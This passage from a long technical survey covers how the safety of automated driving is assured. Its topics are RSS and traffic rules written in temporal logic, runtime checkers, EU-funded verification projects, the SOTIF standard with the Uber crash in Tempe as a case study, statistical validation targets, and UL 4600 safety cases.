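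RSS covers collisions, but a car must also obey traffic law, which was written for people. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, point out that traffic rules are too vague as written for a machine to follow or check. They translated a set of rules for dual carriageways into linear temporal logic, a language for stating what must hold always, next or eventually.

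A rule about following distance could look like this in a related language, metric temporal logic:

G [ Behind ∧ ¬O[0,3] CutIn → gap ≥ d ]

G means "at every moment", and O[0,3] means "at some moment in the last three seconds". *Behind* means the car is behind another in the same lane, and *CutIn* means the other car is cutting in. The rule requires the car to keep a gap of at least d at all times, except that it has three seconds to restore the gap after another car cuts in. Without this exception, a driver would break the rule whenever another driver cut in too closely.

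The rule's three-second duration limits which logic can express it. According to *TR2MTL* (2024), linear temporal logic is unsuitable for rules that contain durations, but metric and signal temporal logic can express them. Before that paper, researchers had formalised selected rules by hand from the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic and the German traffic code, including rules for motorways, junctions and overtaking. The rule above also needs a formula for d, which RSS can supply.

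A program can check such a rule against recorded traffic without proving anything about the car's software. At 25 images per second, "the last three seconds" means the last 75 images. For each image, the program measures the gap, checks those 75 images for a cut-in and records whether the driver obeyed the rule. Esterle and his co-authors tested their rules this way on a public data set. Such tests can reveal a bad translation of the law, because a rule that nearly every recorded driver breaks may be stricter than the law. But many drivers do follow too closely, so a person still has to decide whether the formula is wrong or the drivers broke the law.

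Translating traffic rules into formal logic by hand is slow. *TR2MTL* uses a large language model to translate them into metric temporal logic. Someone who knows the law has to review the result, because a tool would check a mistranslated rule just as strictly as a correct one. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey, also lists work on exceptions to traffic rules and a formalisation in Isabelle/HOL, a program for writing and checking proofs.

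### Checking the rules while the car drives

A runtime checker can apply the same rules on the road. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes a design with three parts. The main driving system, which may contain neural networks, normally controls the car. A simple backup controller can carry out the proper response. A decision module tests the RSS condition, switches to the backup if the gap becomes too small, and switches back once the gap is comfortably safe.

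Engineers need a proof only for the condition and the backup's response. The main system can be of any complexity, and they can retrain it without redoing the proof. But the decision module needs the positions of other vehicles. If it gets them from the same neural component as the main system, neither will detect a vehicle that the component misses. An end-to-end network may not produce a list of vehicles at all, so the decision module would need its own perception system.

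The proofs have become more rigorous. The 2023 paper on safety architectures calls Mobileye's original proof of the car-following rule informal and cites a later formal proof. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses RSS as a case study in formal verification and testing. Its model lets a car accelerate or brake freely within its limits when it is at a safe distance, and requires the proper response when it is not.

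Several companies have adopted or built such checkers:

| Company | Checker | Reported use |
|---|---|---|
| Mobileye | RSS | Running in its fully automated test fleet by 2019, according to Koopman and colleagues |
| Baidu | First open-source implementation of RSS | Part of its Apollo driving platform from 2019, according to Tom's Hardware |
| Nvidia | Safety Force Field | Part of its software kit for developers |

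Nvidia's checker, Safety Force Field, works on steering and acceleration commands. A display in Nvidia's *DriveWorks SDK Reference* marks each combination of the two as safe or unsafe, and shows the car's command before and after the checker acts on it. Mobileye's *Innovation Requires Originality* (2019) claimed that Safety Force Field resembled Mobileye's own RSS and was inferior to it. A competitor's opinion is weak evidence about quality, but the dispute suggests that both companies saw commercial value in a mathematical safety rule.

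It is harder to tell which cars on the road in 2025 and 2026 depend on these checkers. On its RSS page, Mobileye states that the automated vehicle brakes as soon as the gap falls below the minimum, but names no models and gives no figures on how often this happens. Nvidia's reference describes a tool that carmakers can use, but does not show that any particular car uses it. The 2019 study by Koopman and colleagues comes closest to an outside evaluation, but it examined the equations rather than how cars behave in traffic, and Intel paid for it.

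Researchers also use RSS to assess driving rather than to control the car. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) uses it to classify situations as safe or dangerous. The paper applies the rules only from the automated car's viewpoint, because the car's developers cannot control the other vehicles.

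## What EU-funded research promised and delivered, 2015–2025

Two years before Mobileye published RSS, the EU began funding UnCoVerCPS, a research project on cars that would check each manoeuvre mathematically before carrying it out. Its grant summary on CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, gives the example of a car verifying a lane change before making it, "guaranteeing safety of the passengers". Two later projects, FOCETA and SAFEXPLAIN, focused on the neural components themselves.

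### Checking each manoeuvre before the car makes it

UnCoVerCPS ran from January 2015 to December 2018, with €4.9 million in funding and ten partners. They included Bosch, General Electric (GE), the German Aerospace Center (DLR) and the Technical University of Munich (TUM), which coordinated the project.

Althoff (2018), in *Overview of UnCoVerCPS*, explained why the car should verify traffic situations during the drive. With up to five lanes, ten other vehicles and 20 possible values for each variable, such as speed, position or lane width, there are about 9 × 10⁸¹ possible situations, far too many to verify in advance. But a car is in only one situation at a time, so it can verify just that one.

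The car first works out every position that other road users could reach in the next few seconds. Koschi and Althoff, in *SPOT*, describe a tool for this, which they built at TUM with money from BMW and the German Research Foundation. Take a vehicle at position p with velocity v that cannot brake, accelerate or swerve harder than a. After t seconds it must be somewhere in a circle with

centre = p + vt, radius = ½at²

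For a car travelling at 50 km/h, with a at 8 m/s², the circle grows quickly:

| Time | Distance from the starting point to the centre | Radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 6.9 m | 1 m |
| 1 s | 13.9 m | 4 m |
| 2 s | 27.8 m | 16 m |
| 3 s | 41.7 m | 36 m |

After three seconds, the circle covers every lane of an ordinary road and both pavements. If the checking car had to stay out of all that space, it could hardly move, so SPOT also assumes that other drivers obey certain traffic rules: they stay on the road, do not reverse, do not cut in dangerously close to the checking car and do not exceed the speed limit by more than a set margin. With a limit of 50 km/h and a margin of 20%, the other car can get about 50 m ahead in three seconds instead of 78 m.

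When a driver breaks one of these rules, SPOT drops the assumption for that driver and enlarges the area. For example, if somebody cuts in too closely, the tool starts predicting that car's movements in its new lane. The new prediction may come too late to avoid a crash, in which case Koschi and Althoff hold the other driver solely responsible. The guarantee, like that of RSS, is therefore that the car will not *cause* a collision.

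Next, the car calculates the area that it could itself occupy, allowing for imperfect steering and braking. It does this for the start of the manoeuvre it wants to make, followed by an emergency manoeuvre that ends in a standstill. The plan passes if

∀t ∈ [0, T] : E(t) ∩ O(t) = ∅

Here E(t) is the area the car could occupy at time t, O(t) is the area that anyone or anything else could occupy, and T is the end of the plan. The two areas must never overlap. If the plan passes, the car carries out the first part of it and starts checking the next plan. If the car finds no new plan that passes, it carries out the already verified emergency manoeuvre from the previous plan.

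The proof uses induction, as with RSS. The car starts with a verified way to stop and replaces it only after verifying another. The proof also assumes that a car stopped in a suitable lane is safe, although another driver can still hit a car stopped on a motorway.

### The demonstrator

*Automated Driving and Conformance Testing* (Heß and Rausch, 2018) described how DLR and Bosch made the calculation fast enough to finish before the situation changes. They modelled the car with six quantities: two each for position and velocity, one for direction and one for how fast it is turning. From this model they calculated about 12,000 short manoeuvres in advance, along with the area the car could occupy during each. On the road, the software only has to join these into an emergency manoeuvre. It finds a first solution in about 3 milliseconds and repeats the check every 100 milliseconds. In one experiment,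 a real test car negotiated lane changes by radio with a simulated one.

A related system from TUM shows how much the result depends on the assumptions. In *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, Pek, Koschi and Althoff simulated a car driving at 50 km/h towards a pedestrian 20 m ahead and 2 m to the side, who then steps into the road against a red light. The software took 14 milliseconds to find and verify a safe emergency manoeuvre. A car braking at 8 m/s² needs about 12 m to stop from that speed.

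However, the researchers assumed that pedestrians accelerate at no more than 0.6 m/s². Under that assumption, a person walking at 1.4 m/s could cover at most 4 m in the next two seconds. Someone who broke into a run at 2 m/s² would cover nearly 7 m and leave the area the car had checked. The proof therefore depends on the assumed acceleration limit, just as RSS depends on its assumed braking values.

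The proof also concerns a model of the car, which no real car follows exactly. The UnCoVerCPS engineers recorded the DLR car's manoeuvres and checked whether each measured position lay inside the area that the model predicted. If one did not, they had to allow for larger errors in the model. Bosch added a program that searches for the manoeuvres most likely to take the car outside this area. It also estimates the probability that a randomly chosen manoeuvre would do so. The engineers stop testing when this probability is low enough, so the guarantee depends partly on an estimate from tests.

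### A proof for the planner, an assumption about perception

In the TUM design, the verification software sits between the planner, which decides where the car should go, and the controller, which steers and brakes. It is a runtime checker, so the planner can contain a neural network. Pek and his co-authors argued that carmakers would no longer need to certify the planner under ISO 26262, only the checker. The checker's prototype had a few thousand lines of code, few enough for a model checker to verify.

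This is a substantial benefit for a neural planner, but as with RSS, the proof depends on the detector's list of road users. The checker can allow for errors in their measured positions and speeds by starting with a larger area, but it can't allow for a pedestrian the detector missed. UnCoVerCPS also took the surrounding scene as an input, so both systems depended on the car having detected every road user.

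Another partner in UnCoVerCPS, the small British company R.U. Robots, found that the checker was also harder to separate from the rest of the system than expected. The company wanted to use the method on a robot that assembles food next to human workers. *Final Report on Dissemination and Exploitation* (Althoff, Pérez and colleagues, 2019) reports that the company had assumed, "somewhat naively", that it could wrap the safety system around the existing controls. But large parts of the robot's trajectory planning and low-level control would also have to meet SIL 2 under IEC 61508. The company could arrange this on its own robot but not on one from another manufacturer. Although the finding concerns a robot arm rather than a car, it is a reason for caution about the claim that only the checker needs certification.

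### Where the UnCoVerCPS results went

The project produced 123 conference papers, 26 journal articles and new versions of two open-source verification tools, CORA and SpaceEx. Commercial use was more limited, as the final report shows:

| Partner | Situation at the end of the project |
|---|---|
| Bosch | Using the method in a research project that generates test cases for its motorway-driving software |
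| Esterel Technologies, a subsidiary of Ansys | Its modelling tool SCADE Hybrid had become part of a commercial product for simulating machines |
| GE | Had left the consortium at the end of 2017, after closing its research centre near Munich |
| R.U. Robots | Needed at least £4 million to develop its robot and had found no investor |

Bosch's use is the most relevant to cars. The method was designed to prove each manoeuvre safe on the road, but Bosch's engineers used it to write better laboratory tests. They calculated the positions that other road users could reach and used them as a specification for testing the planning software. Ansys sold SCADE Hybrid for predicting when machines will need maintenance.

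Bosch had hoped for more. It expected early development to take two to four years, and building the method into a production car to take about two more. It was also talking to the certification company TÜV Süd, hoping for a letter or certificate endorsing the approach. TÜV Süd had responded very positively, according to Althoff and his co-authors, but the talks were still going on when the project ended.

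The link to standards is weak. DLR took part in a meeting on standards for communication between vehicles in 2015, and Bosch discussed safety arguments with PEGASUS, a German project on automated driving, in 2018. These contacts show that people in the field heard about the method, but the final report doesn't name any standard that adopted it or any production car that used it.

Pek, Manzinger and colleagues later extended the method to city traffic in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (2020). According to TUM's *The accident preventers* (2020), they tested it in simulations built from data that an automated car had recorded in Munich. The software prevented accidents without making the car drive worse. BMW, the German economics ministry and the German Research Foundation paid for this work, so it doesn't count as a result of the EU grant,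 although Althoff led both projects.

### FOCETA: formal specifications for systems that keep changing

FOCETA, which ended in October 2023, dealt with systems that manufacturers keep updating after sale. If a carmaker finds that its pedestrian detector misses people with umbrellas, it can retrain the detector, but it may then have to verify the whole car again. CORDIS's *Continuous engineering for new-era, complex smart robotics* lists avoiding this repeat verification among the project's aims. Verimag's *Foundations for Engineering Trustworthy Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* adds the more ambitious goal of using established engineering methods "to formally verify or synthesize ML components".

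The proposed solution was to give each component a contract stating what it assumes and what it guarantees. A braking controller, for example, might guarantee that the car stops in time, assuming that the detector reports every pedestrian within 50 m. The detector's contract would guarantee this reporting. After retraining the detector, engineers would have to recheck only the detector against its contract, because the controller's contract has not changed.

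This could save a lot of work, but it doesn't make the detector easier to verify. Its contract still requires it to detect every pedestrian within a given distance. If engineers weaken the contract to something they can measure, such as missing no more than 7% of pedestrians, the controller can no longer guarantee that the car will stop in time.

According to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, the finished method uses formal specifications from initial design through driving on the road. With the braking rule, for example, engineers would write the formula during design and use it to judge tests in simulation. A monitor in the car would evaluate the same formula during the drive and trigger a correction if the car broke the rule. Engineers use what they learn from such violations in the next version of the software.

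The main demonstration was an automated valet parking system with two learned components. The researchers ran it in simulation with models of the vehicle, its sensors and the traffic. For one scenario, they combined five techniques for writing and analysing requirements, five for testing the design and five for monitoring the running system. They also used a laboratory test bench to apply the method to a pump that controls anaesthetic doses.

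CORDIS describes FOCETA's methods as a way "to rigorously verify" convolutional networks, but most of the methods it lists are forms of testing. These include tests chosen to cover more of the network's behaviour, tests guided by explanations of its decisions, and tests that introduce deliberate faults. The exception is equivalence checking, which compares two networks and could show whether a retrained detector still behaves like the old one. The project also produced a report on the formal verification of learned components, which CORDIS's *Foundations for Continuous Engineering of Trustworthy Autonomy* lists among its deliverables. But the summary of results mentions no proof about either learned component in the parking system.

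FOCETA relied heavily on monitoring instead. Two of its tools, DeepBox and LiMP, look for errors in a network's object detections while the system runs. Another, TEMPEST, calculates a "shield" that enforces a safety specification on the system's actions. The detection monitors address the gap that UnCoVerCPS left open, because they check the list of detected objects rather than assuming it is correct. The summary gives no figures for how many errors these monitors catch, or for its claim that FOCETA "significantly reduces" design and verification time.

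FOCETA has a clearer link to a car safety standard than UnCoVerCPS does. CORDIS reports that the project contributed its valet parking example to ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on AI in road vehicles that ISO was then preparing. This is the project's own account, and it doesn't specify which part of the document came from the example or whether the committee changed anything because of it. The account shows that the researchers took part in writing the standard, but not that their formal methods became requirements.

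### SAFEXPLAIN: limiting what the network decides

SAFEXPLAIN ran from October 2022 to September 2025 with six partners, according to AIODP, a European portal for AI research. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center (BSC) coordinated it. According to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, the project started from the mismatch between safety standards and the way engineers develop learned software. Salay and colleagues had already found this mismatch in ISO 26262.

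The project promised networks whose decisions people could explain and trace, and what HiPEAC's *Safe and Explainable Critical Embedded Systems Based on AI* calls "new strategies to prove correct operations". It planned to demonstrate these in a car, a train and a spacecraft. "Prove" here seems to have meant giving an assessor convincing evidence. RISE's *Safe and explainable critical embedded systems based on AI* outlines a two-part method, and neither part requires a mathematical proof about the network.

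One part is to make the network explainable, so that engineers can judge whether to trust a particular prediction. The other is a set of safety patterns, which are reusable designs for the system around the network. The right pattern depends on how much the system relies on the network, because greater reliance requires more checks. In a car, a detector might only warn the driver, request braking that a radar has to confirm, or trigger braking on its own.

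The partners also wanted to keep software of different importance separate on the same computer. According to BSC, makers could then certify each application for its own integrity level instead of certifying them all for the highest. This matters for neural components because Salay and colleagues had found that the ISO 26262 methods that still applied to them were mostly those for the lower integrity levels.

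By July 2025 the project had built a small-scale demonstrator, according to insideHPC's *BSC's SAFEXPLAIN Project* (2025). It monitors the AI while the system runs, and the AI influences decisions but does not make them alone. insideHPC reports that the technology makes such systems "safe by construction, without compromising performance". A small demonstrator can't establish that for a car in traffic, and the design is safe only if the other parts catch the AI's mistakes. For example, requiring radar to confirm each braking request will prevent some braking for obstacles that aren't there, but it can also stop the car from braking for a pedestrian the radar misses.

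insideHPC also describes SAFEXPLAIN as complementing standards on the safety of the intended functionality. This means that a company could use the two together. It is not evidence that a standards committee adopted the project's patterns or that a carmaker has put them into production.

### KI Absicherung: a German comparison

The German project KI Absicherung (roughly "safeguarding AI") worked on the component that UnCoVerCPS had assumed to be correct. Germany's federal economics ministry, not the EU, funded the project, which ran from 2019 to 2022. Volkswagen led a large group of carmakers, suppliers and research institutes, which used a neural network that detects pedestrians in camera images as its example.

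The partners started from known weaknesses of neural networks, such as high confidence in wrong answers and sensitivity to small changes in the image, rather than trying to prove that the detector finds every pedestrian. For each weakness, they looked for ways to measure and reduce it, then used the measurements as evidence in a structured safety argument. They relied heavily on computer-generated street scenes, in which they could vary the lighting or a pedestrian's clothing and already knew where every person was. Results on these images support the safety argument only to the extent that the detector behaves the same way on real ones.

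## SOTIF and the move from specification to residual risk, 2019–2022

A pedestrian detector that misses someone may be working as designed, with no broken wire or programming error. ISO 26262 does not cover this case because it "assumes that the intended functionality is safe", according to ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). ISO therefore wrote a second standard on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which covers hazards that arise when nothing has malfunctioned but the system is not good enough. Work began in 2016, according to *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023). ISO published a preliminary version, ISO/PAS 21448, in January 2019 and the full standard, ISO 21448, in June 2022.

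### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An automated driving system, which performs the whole driving task while it is active, was driving the car at about 44 mph under the supervision of a human operator. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated, and NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* sets out its findings. From the car's records, NTSB reconstructed how the system had classified her:

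| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
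| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The sensors detected the pedestrian early enough for the car to stop. The car was 74 m away 3.9 seconds before impact and needed only about 42 m to stop, even within Uber's limits on how hard and how abruptly it could brake. Whenever the software changed an object's classification, it discarded the object's past positions, so it kept losing the evidence that she was moving steadily across the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian and was not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

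When the software predicted a collision, 1.2 seconds before impact, avoiding it would have taken harder braking than the design allowed. The system then delayed braking for one second, as Uber had programmed it to do to prevent violent braking for false alarms. The operator had been looking down towards a phone and took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

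The driving system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip. NTSB did not assess the car against ISO 26262, but the software's behaviour followed from its design, so checking the code against that design might have found nothing wrong. ISO accepts that the design itself could be called a fault, but considers that such shortcomings need different measures from those in ISO 26262.

Uber changed the design so that the software keeps an object's past positions after reclassifying it. The company told the NTSB that the revised software would have begun braking more than four seconds before the impact (Fortune, 2019).

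### Known and unknown, safe and unsafe

ISO calls such a shortcoming a functional insufficiency. It can be in the specification, such as a design that ignores people crossing away from crosswalks, or in performance, such as software that cannot consistently classify what it has detected. A triggering condition is the circumstance that turns the insufficiency into dangerous behaviour. In Tempe, it was a person pushing a bicycle across the road away from a crosswalk.

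The SOTIF method sorts driving scenarios into four areas. The examples here are for an emergency-braking system:

| Area | Scenario | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Known and safe | An adult crosses in daylight, and tests show that the car brakes |
| 2 | Known and unsafe | Engineers know that a certain object makes the car brake for nothing |
| 3 | Unknown and unsafe | An object that nobody has considered makes the car brake for nothing |
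| 4 | Unknown and safe | The car would cope with an odd situation that nobody has considered |

Engineers try to shrink areas 2 and 3. They search for unknown hazardous scenarios, which move from area 3 to area 2 once found, and then change the system to move them into area 1. *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2022) contrasts this process with the V model. Under SOTIF, each newly discovered hazard can send engineers back to change the specification. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) identifies SOTIF's new element as its explicit treatment of unknown, unsafe scenarios.

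### One triggering condition from start to finish

Spanfelner and colleagues give the example of a radar that mistakes a drinks can for a car. ISO 21448 has its own worked example of unintended braking by an emergency-braking system, but the figures here are illustrative.

The engineers first describe the system and identify dangerous behaviour it could show. Ghost braking is one example, because the car behind may not stop in time. Under ISO 21448, the engineers then judge whether the resulting hazards are harmless or generally controllable, rather than assigning an ASIL. A rear-end collision is neither, so they must deal with ghost braking.

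They then set an acceptance criterion, which defines how much residual risk is reasonable. In ISO's example, unnecessary braking (ghost braking) must not happen more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. If a country's drivers cover 600 billion km a year and cause 60,000 such collisions, the limit is one ghost braking event per 10 million km.

Next, the engineers look for insufficiencies and triggering conditions. ISO suggests methods that include analysing the requirements, the operational design domain and field experience, according to *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024). Somebody discovers that a can lying at a certain angle reflects radar as strongly as a car does, which moves this scenario from area 3 to area 2. The engineers change the design so that the car brakes only if a camera also detects an obstacle. They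 then repeat the hazard analysis, because the camera might miss a real car at night.

Engineers test the known scenario by placing cans at many angles and distances on a test track. To find unknown scenarios, they drive on ordinary roads and record every instance of ghost braking, whatever its cause. The validation target is the distance they must drive without ghost braking to argue that the system meets the acceptance criterion. Reviewers then decide whether the evidence supports a release. After the sale, the maker monitors the cars, and if some brake for foil balloons, the engineers repeat the process.

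### Statistics in place of proof

Unlike a proof, a validation target only limits how often the system is likely to fail. If failures occur independently at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in n hours is e^(−λn). Setting that chance to 5% gives

λ = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

After n hours without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. To show fewer than one failure in 10 million hours, a developer needs about 30 million failure-free hours, which would take a hundred cars 34 years of driving day and night. For ghost braking, where the limit is one per 10 million km, the target is 30 million km without an occurrence.

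The 95% means that a system exactly at the limit would pass the test only one time in twenty. It doesn't mean that a system that passes is 95% likely to be good enough, as Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*. That probability also depends on how likely each failure rate is assumed to be before the test. If all rates are assumed to be equally likely, reaching 95% again takes 30 million hours. Under another common assumption, Jeffreys' prior, it takes about 19 million hours, so the choice of assumption alone shortens the test by about a third.

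ISO 21448 does not require a particular confidence level, and its example uses one below 70%. The target would be 10 million hours at 63% confidence and 46 million at 99%.

A system that fails on average once in 100 million hours, ten times better than required, still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 30 million hours and so not passing the test. The engineers can't then extend the test, because that would give bad systems a second chance to pass. They can allow one failure if they decide this before starting, but the test must then run for 47 million hours.

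The calculation depends on assumptions that may not hold on the road. It treats failures as independent, which they may not be if, for example, a metal plate on one street triggers ghost braking every time a car passes. The test routes must resemble customers' driving, so millions of hours in Arizona provide little evidence about snow. Testers must also notice every failure, which is easy for ghost braking but harder when the system fails to detect a pedestrian who is not in the car's way.

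### Ways to drive less

Betschinske and colleagues compared ten ways of reducing the test distance, in a study funded by the car supplier Continental. One way is to account for most ghost braking being harmless. If another car is close behind in one out of ten cases of ghost braking, and its driver cannot avoid a collision in one out of ten of those, then one collision per 10 million km corresponds to one ghost braking per 100,000 km. The required test distance then falls from 30 million km to 300,000 km.

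That saving depends entirely on the two fractions. Putze and colleagues object that ISO's example takes such fractions from field data, although they can depend on the system itself. A car that prefers motorways, for instance, will meet more lorries. They also object that the example considers only one dangerous behaviour for each kind of harm. A sheet of ice on a lorry's roof can injure people in the car behind because that car followed too closely, or because it swerved badly when the ice fell. Their corrected formula adds up all the known combinations:

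P(harm) ≤ Σ P(T) · P(B | T) · P(E | B, T) · P(harm | E, B, T)

T is the triggering condition, B is the dangerous behaviour, and E is the hazardous event, in which the behaviour occurs in a situation where it can hurt someone. In the first route to injury, T is the ice on the roof, B is the short following distance, and E is the ice coming loose. Developers must then justify every probability in the sum.

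Engineers can use simulation to avoid repeating the whole drive after each software change. They record the sensor data once and run each new version of the software on the recording. This suits ghost braking, because they only need to know whether the software would have braked. But if they change or move a sensor, the old recordings no longer show what it would have detected.

Scenario-based testing lets engineers estimate a system's failure rate without years of driving. They list the scenarios in the operational design domain, estimate how often each occurs, simulate the system's response and add up the expected failures. If another car cuts in twice an hour, and the simulated system fails in one cut-in per million, cut-ins alone contribute two failures per million hours. That is 20 times a limit of one failure per 10 million hours.

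The result can be no more reliable than the simulation and the list of scenarios. Engineers can test only some speeds and distances, and a system that passes at two neighbouring speeds may still fail at a speed between them. Coverage measures show how much of a chosen set of scenarios the tests include, but Betschinske and colleagues found no published threshold for sufficient coverage.

Betschinske and colleagues were more hopeful about extrapolating from near misses, which are far more common than crashes. Earlier studies had used this method to estimate collision rates from much less driving. Their estimates matched accident statistics but depended on how the researchers measured a near miss. Betschinske and colleagues concluded that no method could fully replace driving on real roads.

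### From the 2019 specification to the 2022 standard

ISO widened the scope between the two versions. The automation levels in the table run from 1 to 5. At levels 1 and 2, a driver supervises the car. From level 3 up, the system performs the whole driving task under at least some conditions.

| | ISO/PAS 21448 (2019) | ISO 21448 (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 54 pages | 181 pages |
| Automation levels | 1 and 2; higher levels may need additional measures | 1 to 5 |
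| Monitoring after sale | No separate clause | Separate clause |
| Machine learning | Named in the introduction; short annex on training | AI explicitly in scope; longer guidance in an annex |
| Formal methods | No heading in the contents | No heading in the contents |

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019) gives machine learning as an example of a function that may fail to understand a situation. In *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262*, Radlak, Szczepankiewicz and colleagues concluded that neither this document nor ISO 26262 offered a way to make systems with learned components safe. The 2022 standard explicitly covers the insufficiencies of AI algorithms. Its guidance on machine learning is in Annex D.2, which Simkin's *AI and Functional Safety* (2023) lists among the relevant automotive documents. The annex is informative,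 meaning that it gives advice rather than requirements.

Neither version strengthened the role of proof. The 2022 introduction lists reviews, tests, simulation and long-term driving as its examples of verification and validation. While ISO was drafting the 2019 version, Salay and Czarnecki noted that it would not, unlike ISO 26262, set requirements for software methods. Developers can still use formal methods to meet the standard's aims. *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues, 2022) recommends reachability analysis, the kind of calculation that UnCoVerCPS used.

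Putze and colleagues found that the 2022 standard has few binding requirements, and that its clauses on hazards, triggering conditions and test strategy all allow a developer to evaluate risk without quantifying it. They also found circular definitions. The standard defines a hazard in terms of "hazardous behaviour", which it never defines, and explains that behaviour using terms that depend on it.

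The statistical approach is harder to apply at higher automation levels. Betschinske and colleagues quote a draft of ISO/TS 5083, a later specification, that suggests about as much road testing for level 3 as for current level 2 systems. The usual calculation would give a distance that nobody could drive, so the draft's suggestion rests on judgement instead. In October 2025, ISO marked the 2022 standard for revision.

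### Scenarios nobody has listed

Critics object that nobody can count unknown scenarios, so nobody can tell what share a developer has covered. Betschinske and colleagues think it is probably impossible to describe every real-world influence on a car, and collecting more data may never achieve full coverage. Putze and colleagues' corrected formula has the same limit, because it assumes all harm comes from combinations the engineers have already identified.

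If the test driving is representative, a road test can measure the total failure rate without anyone listing the causes, but it doesn't make rare causes easy to remove. Suppose 1,000 situations each make the system fail, and each occurs once in 100 million hours. Together they cause a failure every 100,000 hours. In 30 million hours, the test cars would encounter about 259 of them. If the engineers fixed all 259, the other 741 would still cause 74 times as many failures as a limit of one in 10 million hours allows. A new test would soon show that the system still fails, but each new failure would lead the engineers to only one of the remaining causes.

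Researchers have also proposed estimating the probability that they have missed a scenario. If a type of scenario occurs on average once per 10,000 km, there is a 5% chance that 30,000 km of recordings contain no example of it. Such an estimate can show that common scenarios are probably on the list, but not how many rare ones are missing or how dangerous the missing ones are.

Another approach is for the car to recognise unfamiliar situations as it drives. Henriksson and colleagues argue that the SOTIF process should treat unfamiliar camera images as a hazard and require a supervisor, a monitor that rejects them. They tested three supervisors on four networks trained to classify small photographs. To reject 95% of the photographs from an unfamiliar collection, the supervisors also had to reject between 46% and 72% of the familiar ones, too many for practical use in a car. When the unfamiliar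 images were random noise, which should be easy to recognise, the share of familiar photographs rejected ranged from under 1% for one network to nearly 100% for another.

The crash in Tempe suggests that some dangerous scenarios are unknown only because nobody has looked for them. Uber's cars had driven that test route about 50,000 times. Near the crash site, the median had brickwork that looked like a path and signs forbidding pedestrians to cross. A team that listed triggering conditions for this road would probably have included someone crossing there. The NTSB concluded that Uber had not adequately managed the "anticipated safety risk" of its system's functional limitations.

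## UL 4600 and the safety case, 2020–2026

In April 2018, a month after the crash in Tempe, Mike Wagner of the safety company Edge Case Research gave a talk on self-driving cars to Underwriters Laboratories (UL), an American organisation that writes safety standards. The talk led to UL 4600, which UL published on 1 April 2020 as the first standard dedicated to fully autonomous vehicles. In Mobility Engineering Technology's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, Philip Koopman, Wagner's colleague and the standard's lead technical contributor, summarised its main idea: "We're standardizing the safety case."

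UL 4600 covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. It sets out what their safety case must address and how to judge it, but leaves the design and the choice of tests to the developer. For example, a developer must keep a hazard log but does not have to follow the V model, according to UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020).

### Prompts and exclusions

Each clause in UL 4600 sets a requirement and then lists "prompt elements", which are things the developer might have overlooked. UL grades each element as mandatory, required, highly recommended or recommended. Examples include lightning striking a moving car and black tyre treads lying on fresh black asphalt. The lists take up most of the standard's 281 pages.

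A developer must consider every prompt and argue that the risk is acceptable, but the car does not have to handle every situation listed. UL (2023) gives the example of a car whose operational design domain excludes snow. Snow may still fall during a journey, so the developer must argue that the car can stop safely in its lane and show that this will happen rarely enough to be acceptable. SMIRK, the simulated emergency-braking system, excludes people sitting or lying on the road. Under UL 4600, its developers would have to argue that leaving these people out does not create an unacceptable risk.

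The lists are meant to catch omissions like Uber's failure to plan for people crossing the road outside a crosswalk. They can't guarantee that a team thinks of everything, and UL calls its own requirements "necessary, but possibly not sufficient".

UL 4600 also sets no pass mark, as Radlak and colleagues noted. It defines "safe" as having an acceptable risk as defined by the safety case. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out that this lets whoever writes the case decide what "safe" means. UL treats how much risk society should accept as outside the standard's scope. Two companies could therefore both conform while accepting very different crash rates, and an outsider would have to read their safety cases to find out.

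### Machine learning and formal methods

The final draft of UL 4600 has sections on sensing, perception and machine learning. According to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving*, a developer who claims that perception works acceptably must report how often it misses objects and how often it detects objects that are not there. Other measures are optional. The 2023 edition also covers the effects of inaccurate, incomplete or biased training data, and of imprecise simulations.

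This still leaves open what replaces a specification for a neural component. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) treats the component's functional requirements as contained in its training data. An assessor can examine that data, but Spanfelner and colleagues' objection still applies, because examples do not specify the right answer for any other image. The templates' argument about requirements therefore also covers how engineers build and validate the data.

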